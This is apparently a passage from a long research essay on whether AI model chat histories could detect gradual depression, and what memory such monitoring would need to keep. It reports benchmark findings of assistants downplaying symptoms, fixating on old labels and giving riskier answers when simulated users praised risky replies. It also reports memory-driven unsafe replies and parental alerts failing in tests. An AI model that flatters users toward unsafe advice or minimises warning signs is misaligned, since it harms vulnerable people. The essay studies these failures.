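Someone who moves from the second row to the first is doing no worse and has only learned that the assistant is a good listener. Yet the share of bad days in their chat history triples, which is a bigger jump than the real decline in the fourth row produces. In the last row, someone has started using the assistant for work and is having twice as many bad days. Fewer of those days appear in the chat history than before, and they make up a smaller share of it, so the person seems to have recovered.

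A standard correction is to divide the number of bad days seen by the chance that the person writes on a bad day, and likewise for good days. Here 12/0.6 and 8/0.1 give the true counts of 20 bad days and 80 good days. But we can't get those chances from the logs, because they contain nothing about the days when the person didn't write.

Users probably do disclose more to an assistant over time. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, obtained the chat histories of 300 users, who had requested them from OpenAI under European data protection law. Over about three years, the users disclosed more, and more varied, personal data. The share of conversations about mental health was 19% higher with GPT-4o than with an early model. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How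 close people felt to the chatbot changed mainly with repeated exposure, whether or not it remembered them, so a user may begin to open up within a week.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that such trends are large. In logs from two chatbots, individual users changed little over time, and most of the change in the population came from new users. But a small average change can hide a few people whose habits changed completely, and they are the ones who would trigger an alert.

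Mood and chatbot use can also affect each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. People who felt less connected to others later turned to chatbots for company more often, and on one measure, increased use also predicted more loneliness. The analyses were exploratory, but if the pattern is real, writing more often is a weak sign of trouble.

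### Silence

A user who stops writing may have recovered, withdrawn from everything or switched to another assistant. In Sehgal's study, 128 of the 766 participants had no conversations in the two weeks before the survey. They made up 16% of the people with more symptoms and 17% of the others, so silence didn't help tell the two groups apart. It might still be a useful sign in someone who normally writes every day.

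Some people also stop using chatbots altogether. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and later invited them to answer again. Of the 439 who did, 108 no longer used chatbots. It is unknown whether the 743 who didn't answer had stopped too.

Users can write freely about some subjects without mentioning others. According to *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect*, 77 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, reported a stressful life event in a survey, but only about 10% had mentioned it in a post. People probably tell a private chatbot more than they tell the public, but an assistant still can't assume that nothing stressful has happened just because the user hasn't brought anything up.

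### Other reasons why the words change

Most conversations are about tasks, and tasks change for reasons unrelated to mood. In Sehgal's study, people with more symptoms used fewer words about work and wrote more often at night. Someone on parental leave would do the same.

Fiction makes chat histories harder to interpret because a novelist who is well may write about a suicidal character. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions to the labelling model many times to help it tell role-play from sincere statements. Two of them then checked its most serious labels by hand and confirmed 69 of the 81 messages labelled as expressing suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 labelled as expressing violent thoughts.

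Several people may also share one account. If a teenager starts using a parent's login, the history could show sudden trouble with sleep, school and friends. A change-point model would detect the switch between writers but misclassify it as a change in one person's state.

Updates to the assistant can also change what people write. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined users who had settled into a way of writing to GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a new user's. An update can matter even when the assistant's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated its tests after less than two months and found that the models behaved very differently through the same interface.

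Software updates are the easiest of these confounds to deal with because they affect many users at once. If thousands of people start to seem gloomier on the same day, an update is probably the cause, and subtracting the average change among all users would remove much of the effect. This comparison can't show whether several people are sharing an account or a user is writing a novel.

The assistant also influences what users write during a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people adapt their language to ChatGPT about as much as they do to another person. *Mind the Style* (2026) found only limited adaptation in short chats about a navigation task, and leaves longer conversations to later research. The assistant's influence on the subject may matter more than its influence on style. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues analysed, the share of conversations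 in which the user took up a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%. If an assistant asks how someone is coping, the answer will be about coping, and a system that scores the answer may partly be measuring the effect of the question.

Signs of depression can also differ by device. Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026), in *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*, recorded the web and app use of 1,146 German adults for six months and gave them the PHQ-9 every month. On phones, people with more severe symptoms were more active at night and spent more time on social media, messaging and entertainment. On desktop computers, they spent less time on news, shopping and adult content. The study didn't examine chatbots, and only 272 people provided data from both kinds of device. But it suggests that a method developed on desktop chats may fail on phone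 chats, and that someone who merely switches devices may seem to have changed.

Wang's study also had repeated symptom scores from the same people, which Sehgal's did not, but those scores changed little. About 79% of the variance was between people, and a person's score typically fluctuated by only 2.6 points around their own average. With so little change to analyze, Wang and colleagues treat their within-person analyses as exploratory. They did find a few within-person associations, such as more severe symptoms in months with more night-time phone use.

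### The missing study

Several studies have some of what is needed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 300,000 messages from 981 people, along with measures of loneliness and social life, but for only four weeks. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT obtained explicit consent to analyse individual participants' data and registered their questions in advance.

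Smaller studies have combined chats with momentary ratings. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) compared a companion app's estimates of emotion with people's own ratings of the same moment, but in only 19 people. *Beyond Her* (2026) collected mood reports three times a day from 102 users of role-play companions. Both studies lasted 14 days, which is too short to observe a two-week decline and a baseline before it.

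Simulation can't fill the gap. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) is a benchmark for tracking PHQ-8 scores over five counselling sessions, in which one language model plays the client and another the counsellor. The benchmark sets the client's symptoms before generating each dialogue, so the correct scores are known exactly. But the simulated client attends every session and shows its assigned symptoms, whereas real users can stay away or talk about something else.

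A decisive study would follow consenting users of a general assistant for about a year and collect the following:

| Data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Chat history, including the year before enrolment | Shows how people wrote before they knew of the study |
| PHQ-8 every two weeks | Dates each decline to within about a fortnight |
| One mood question every evening, with or without a chat that day | Reveals how often people write on good and bad days |
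| Five questions a day for two weeks, once a quarter | Measures recovery from upsets, which the logs are too sparse to show |
| Monthly form on life events, devices, other assistants and shared logins | Separates a change in mood from a change in circumstances or author |
| Interview after a rise of 5 points or more | Confirms whether the person's daily life has got worse |

The evening question matters most because it would show how likely people are to write on good and bad days, which the logs can't, and whether silence tends to follow good weeks or bad ones. Answering it might also change how people use the assistant. For instance, someone who has just rated their day as terrible might open ChatGPT to talk about it. To check for this, a second group could skip the evening question, donating its histories and taking the PHQ-8 only at the start and end.

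Researchers also need to plan the baseline, as Smit and Snippe recommend after having problems with theirs. Researchers should discard the first few answers, which tend to be too negative.

The study would have to be large, since few people decline in any one month. Estimating a detector's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points requires observing about 96 declines. If 1% of users begin to decline each month, 11.4% will do so within a year, so the study needs about 850 people who stay to the end. *Living with AI Companions* retained 37% of its participants, and at that rate the researchers would have to recruit about 2,300. Enrolling people with a history of depression would produce more declines, but the researchers would still need ordinary users to find out how often the alarms are false.

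Dropout threatens the results as well as the budget. Tieleman and colleagues cite research on a mental health app in which more depressed participants left earlier, and those who weren't improving stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner. A study that lost these people would miss many of the declines it was designed to observe. If participants agreed at the outset, researchers could phone anyone who stopped filling in the questionnaire and keep collecting their chats.

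A cheaper first step would be to invite Sehgal's 766 participants to take the PHQ-8 again and donate their newer conversations. If their scores fluctuate as much as those in Wang's study, about 9% would have worsened by 5 points or more, which is about 67 people if everyone returned and 25 if 37% did. Two scores per person couldn't show when a decline began or how long it had lasted, but comparing them with the conversations would show whether people's messages change at all when their symptoms do.

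## What an assistant would have to remember

The volunteers in such a study would agree to share a year of chats and answers. An assistant that watched for decline in everyday use would also have to store something about each person. Depending on the method, that could be a few numbers or everything that person has written.

### What each method has to store

A control chart needs the least. Besides the baseline mean and SD it keeps one running average, and each day's score can go once it has been added. Even the baseline doesn't require a list of old scores. If n is the number of baseline days, T the total of their scores and Q the total of the squared scores, then

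mean = T / n

variance = (Q − T²/n) / (n − 1),

so three totals are enough. Adjusting for context adds a little. The z-method of Schreuder and colleagues needs eight baseline numbers, a mean and an SD for each of four kinds of day, and their modelling method needs four.

If an assistant kept only the totals, nobody could later find out that a person had been unwell for half of the baseline period, or take those days out. Smit and colleagues still had every rating, so they could try a longer baseline for the patient whose grandmother died.

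For each possible run length, a change-point model stores a probability, a number of weeks and the total number of distressed conversations in those weeks. Subtracting each total from the next longer run's total gives the count for a single week, so anyone who obtained the whole list could reconstruct the user's weekly history. If a user had eight distressed conversations in the last two weeks and nine in the last three, there was one in the earliest of the three. Dropping improbable run lengths, which Adams and MacKay suggest to keep the list short, would make the reconstructed history less exact.

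Early warning signals depend on the order and timing of individual scores, so the system has to keep every score in its window. It also has to keep the results from earlier windows, because the signal is a rise from one window to the next. A language model that judges change directly needs the text, or summaries good enough to replace it, going back far enough to include ordinary weeks.

| Method | What it has to keep | For how long | What a leak would expose |
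|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart | Baseline mean and SD, one running average | As long as monitoring lasts | Whether the person is now worse than usual |
| Chart adjusted for context | Four or eight baseline numbers, one running average | As long as monitoring lasts | Also how strongly bad events affect them |
| Change-point model | A probability, a number of weeks and a total for each run length | Back to the last likely change, perhaps years | Distressed conversations week by week |
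| Early warning signals | About 70 scores for a two-week window, and earlier results | Weeks for the scores, months for the results | Mood several times a day |
| Repeated PHQ-8 | Each total and its date | Months or years | A dated record of symptoms |
| Direct reading | Messages or detailed summaries | Several months at least | Names, events and secrets, including other people's |

Even a small record can do harm. An employer who saw a running average of 0.9 and a limit of 0.55 could conclude that someone is doing badly, without learning that their father has just died. Text reveals far more, and it can reach people the writer never intended. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* mentions that shared chats with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, turned up in Google Search in July 2026.

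### OpenAI's safety summaries

ChatGPT already carries some information about distress from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier high-risk conversations. OpenAI added them because a request that looks harmless on its own can seem alarming next to what the user wrote last week.

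A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long it should count. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't say how long.

OpenAI tested the change on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the gains were 50% and 16%. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before the change, so these figures are hard to interpret. If half of the responses had been safe before, a 39%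 improvement could mean that 69.5% or 89% were safe afterwards, depending on whether OpenAI means per cent or percentage points.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect every relevant conversation until the note expires. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

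Turning memory off doesn't turn this feature off. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that limited safety uses of context are separate from the personalisation settings. It explains how to view and correct ordinary memories but describes no such controls for safety notes.

Later models may handle these situations better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger emerges from the wider context. But outside testers have found that another of the company's safety features, alerts to parents, often failed to respond to explicit statements. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described tests on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's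 *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. Because the tests concerned parental alerts, they don't show whether ChatGPT wrote safety notes about the same conversations.

### What the notes leave out

A safety summary can connect two dangerous conversations, but it can't show that someone has got worse. ChatGPT writes one only when something acute has happened, so a user's summaries don't describe ordinary weeks to compare with the bad ones. If Rottenberg had told such an assistant only what she first told her parents, that she was anxious and sleeping badly, it would probably not have written a summary.

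Deleting notes after a short time also makes slow decline harder to detect. Suppose a user's scores drift by half a point a day for two months, as in the earlier example, and a system scores one conversation every other day and deletes each score after 30 days. It can only compare the newer half of its remaining scores with the older half. The two halves differ by 7.5 points, but if single scores vary by 15 points, the error of that difference is about 7.7. If the system had kept the average of 50 baseline scores, it could compare the latest 15 days with that average. By the end of the drift, the difference would be about 26 points, with an error of about 6.

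OpenAI had good reasons to keep the notes narrow anyway. It wants ChatGPT to connect warning signs without overreacting in ordinary conversations, and notes about every low mood would mostly describe distress that passes. Users also can't switch the notes off with their memory settings, which is much easier to justify for narrow notes than for a lasting record of users' moods.

Keeping data for safety also has a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. The company expected the plan to be unpopular with customers but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. A slow decline is also spread over many conversations, and 30 days would seldom cover both the decline and a baseline.

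### What ordinary memory keeps

The general memory features of the leading assistants last longer than safety notes. ChatGPT has had one since 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, updated June 2025) describes short-term continuity between chats for free users and a longer-term understanding for paying users. The current version continually updates a summary of what seems relevant about the user. This helps with everyday requests such as recipes, but if an update replaces "sleeps well" with "sleeps badly", the assistant no longer has the earlier entry it would need to detect a decline.

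Anthropic is more cautious about health. Its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves separate topics as the user chats, but saves nothing about health unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. Claude then displays a notice each time it saves something sensitive, and the user can read, edit or delete the entry. Anthropic's announcement of the setting, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives a gluten allergy as its example.

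Claude offers the setting in a chat the first time it declines to save something sensitive, and it saves nothing from before the user agrees. If someone accepts when they first mention feeling low, their record would start in a bad week, with no baseline from when they were well for comparison.

Google's Gemini is more permissive. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (Google, 2026) says that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise replies when Memory is on. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper about combining personal data from several of the company's products, adds that the model is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about health, though it will discuss the subject if asked.

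Venkatachary acknowledges that the model may still miss a divorce or a death in the family and suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It may also confuse dates, overlook a correction or attribute a relative's interests to the user. These errors would be especially damaging in a system that adjusts mood scores for events, because the adjustment depends on a correct record of those events.

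### How memory can make replies worse

Even an accurate memory can lead to bad advice if the assistant relies on it at the wrong moment. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests for such failures in seven areas, including mental health. Two of the failures it defines would make a decline harder to recognise.

An assistant shows "historical label fixation" when it treats an early impression as a stable diagnosis even though the symptoms have changed. In one example, a user with a two-year record of anxiety now sleeps very little but doesn't feel tired, talks very fast and then crashes. The assistant suggests more of the same coping strategies. A clinician would want to ask about mania, which calls for different treatment.

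In "risk minimization", past reassurance leads the assistant to play down present symptoms. For example, a user has woken up feeling heavy and unmotivated for six weeks, and a friend's similar trouble went away by itself. The assistant suggests small daily wins and watching for another week or two, even though the symptoms have already lasted three times the two-week minimum for a persistent decline.

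Xie and colleagues gave models a store of correct and misleading memories, then asked three related questions in a row, adding the model's answer to the store after each round. With memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67%, 55% and 55% of the questions in the three rounds, compared with 27%, 32% and 21% without it. When a simulated user also praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones, the rate rose across the rounds from 66% to 72% to 80%. The simulated user resembles a person who likes being told to wait and dislikes being told to see a doctor.

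An instruction to treat memories critically helped somewhat. Tools for correcting memories and searching the web helped more, lowering Gemini's rates to 19%, 13% and 14% without biased feedback. With biased feedback, the rate still rose to 30% by the third round.

The comparison with and without memory is more informative than these percentages, which don't measure how often assistants fail depressed users. Xie and colleagues planted the misleading memories, and they pooled the mental health results with those from questions about food, parking and refunds. Only 12 of the 108 questions concerned mental health, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026.

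Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested whether harm can arise without planted errors. They had office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar process about 4,000 ordinary messages each, and used real emails from Enron as well. Every 200 messages, they froze the memory and tried the same 40 requests. They counted an unsafe reply only if the same model replied safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe part to something stored.

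Systems gave more unsafe replies as their memory grew. The rate reached roughly 30–50% in the two simulated offices for systems that kept information for a long time and searched it broadly, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for systems with a short memory of recent messages. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests likely to cause trouble, so the rates would be lower in normal use. Changing the order of the messages made less difference than adding more of them.

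Some of the errors they describe have counterparts in mood monitoring. In one, the assistant used an old address from memory despite a correction in the current email. In another, a summary merged two people's severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000. Similarly, if someone slept badly for a week in March and again in October, a summary might merge these two passing episodes into "long-standing insomnia".

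Short, recent, word-for-word memory was the safest kind in the study, but it is nearly useless for seeing slow change. To compare this autumn with last spring, a language model needs long memory with summaries, the combination that tended to fail most. A filter might help. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that checks what a system has retrieved before it replies. It caught 97–98% of the unsafe cases, but judging from their other figures, only about half of its warnings were right.

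Better recall wouldn't guarantee better care, either. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated 14,256 long relationships between a user and an assistant with memory, based on the donated chat histories of 22 people. Each simulation had 60 sessions. In most simulations, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety halfway through, and in some the user later returned to it. The scripts for these returns included steady recovery, stalled progress and a mixture of hope and hopelessness.

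After a crisis, the assistant's advice fit the user's readiness less well than in matching conversations without a crisis. When the advice didn't fit, it usually recommended steps too early, especially if recovery had stalled. The advice was rarely plainly counterproductive, but it often left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up and planning what to do next. The 14,256 runs come from 22 people's lives, a small language model played the users, and only one assistant was tested, so the result may not hold for others. Still, the missing follow-up matters here because an assistant would have to ask again later to learn whether distress had passed.

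### How a label confirms itself

A stored label can also change the evidence used to test it. *PersistBench* (2026) describes how assistants usually give the model a set of long-term memories at the start of each conversation. A note such as "has anxiety" is then present even when the user wants help with a spreadsheet. The assistant may ask about the anxiety, and when the user answers, the system counts another conversation about anxiety.

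Suppose that 5% of someone's conversations show distress when the assistant doesn't bring it up. With the label in memory, the assistant asks about anxiety in 30% of the others, and a third of the answers count as distress. The share rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 × 1/3 = 14.5%.

The person feels the same as before, but the count has almost tripled. A change-point model would date a decline to around the day the assistant saved the label.

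An expiry rule may not break the loop. Suppose the label lapses after a month without distress, and the user has 15 conversations a month. The chance of such a month is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, without the extra questions and 0.855¹⁵, or about 10%, with them. The label is then likely to last for many months because of evidence it helped to create.

The loop can also hide a decline. If the note reads "worries a lot but always recovers", the assistant may answer each new complaint with reassurance. The user gets little from this and stops mentioning how they feel. Fewer conversations then show distress, which seems to confirm the note.

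As part of the remedy, a separate model could score what the user writes without access to stored notes, because memory can also change how a model interprets emotion. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) examines this effect. The separate model could also mark whether the user or the assistant raised the topic. Notes could record dated observations, such as "slept four hours, 3 March", instead of conclusions about what kind of person the user is.

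Training could also teach assistants when not to use a memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects people's preferences between replies that use memory in different ways, and trains a model to judge whether and how a memory should influence the answer. This could stop an assistant from mentioning anxiety in a chat about spreadsheets. But people may also prefer the reply that reassures them, and that kind of feedback made answers less safe in *MemEvoBench*.

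### What the law covers

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and explicit consent is the most obvious one here. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A depression score inferred from emails and recipes would therefore probably count as health data, even if the user had never mentioned being ill. Another exception allows the use of health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and most distressed users are able to. Google's notice lists consent as the legal basis for Gemini's Memory in the EU and the UK, and users can withdraw it.

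The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The definition covers a system that analyses a user's tone of voice, but not one that reads only the words of typed messages.

American rules differ by state, and the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, generally doesn't apply to consumer chatbots. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such information unless it is necessary for a service the consumer has requested, and someone who asks for help with a cover letter hasn't requested mood tracking.

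A 2025 Illinois law bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. New York requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and California requires one for referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. Both of these requirements concern acute danger, as OpenAI's notes do, and neither state's law requires companies to look for gradual decline.

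### Five designs

What happens to the stored information when a user deletes a chat, opens a temporary one or gets a new version of the model? The answers differ a good deal between designs:

| Design | After the user deletes a chat | In a temporary chat | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing about mood is left to remove | Works as in any other chat | No stored scores to disturb |
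| Expiring notes | A note may remain until it expires | Existing notes may still apply | The new model may interpret old notes differently |
| Numbers without text | The chat's effect on the averages remains | Adds no score, so the record has a gap | New scores may not match the baseline |
| Record on the user's device | The user can delete the linked entry too | The device could save a score if the user agrees | The device can rescore old chats if it kept the text |
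| Opt-in mood record | Separate answers remain until the user deletes them | The assistant asks nothing, or saves nothing | The user's own ratings keep their meaning |

An assistant without memory can't form a false long-term impression of anyone. It can still respond to a crisis, but it has no baseline.

The main uncertainty with expiring notes is what deletion and privacy settings do. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that safety context may apply even in a temporary chat with personalisation off, and that OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days. The help page doesn't make clear whether a temporary chat can produce a safety note. Anthropic keeps incognito Claude chats for at least 30 days on Team and Enterprise plans, and Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours. If human reviewers have read an ordinary Gemini chat, Google may keep it, disconnected from the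 user's account, for up to three years after the user deletes it.

Storing summary numbers instead of text protects names and secrets but makes deletion difficult. A conversation scored at 3 SD adds 0.30 to a chart's running average, and after 30 more daily scores only about 4% of that remains. But if the conversation was one of 50 in the baseline, it permanently makes up 2% of the baseline mean. Removing its influence exactly would require its score, which the system has discarded to protect the user.

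A model update causes more trouble. If the new model rates the same messages 5 points higher than the old one, and the person's baseline SD is 10, the chart will show a lasting rise of 0.5 SD and raise repeated false alarms. If the company has kept the old messages, it can rescore the baseline with the new model. Otherwise, it has to run both models side by side for some weeks to estimate the difference, or start a new baseline.

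Keeping the record on the user's phone or laptop would reduce the risk of a large leak from the company and let the user keep the text needed for rescoring. But if the assistant's model runs on the company's servers, any part of the record that influences a reply has to leave the device. A controlling partner who knows the passcode could also read the record, and losing the device could mean losing the baseline.

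The opt-in mood record avoids more of these problems than the others do. The assistant asks the same short question once a week, stores the answer with its date, and shows the results on a graph. A user who sees a rise in November can add a note that they had flu. They can also correct a careless answer, though the old value should ideally stay visible to them so that they don't gradually erase a bad month. Because users score themselves, a new model doesn't change the scale, though rewording the question might.

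Claude's setting for sensitive topics and the editable memory summaries in ChatGPT and Gemini already provide some of the controls a mood record would need. These memory systems store facts about people, but a mood record needs regular measurements, including from weeks when nothing is wrong. Users would have to start while they were well and keep answering questions about their mood for months, and many would lose interest long before the record became useful.
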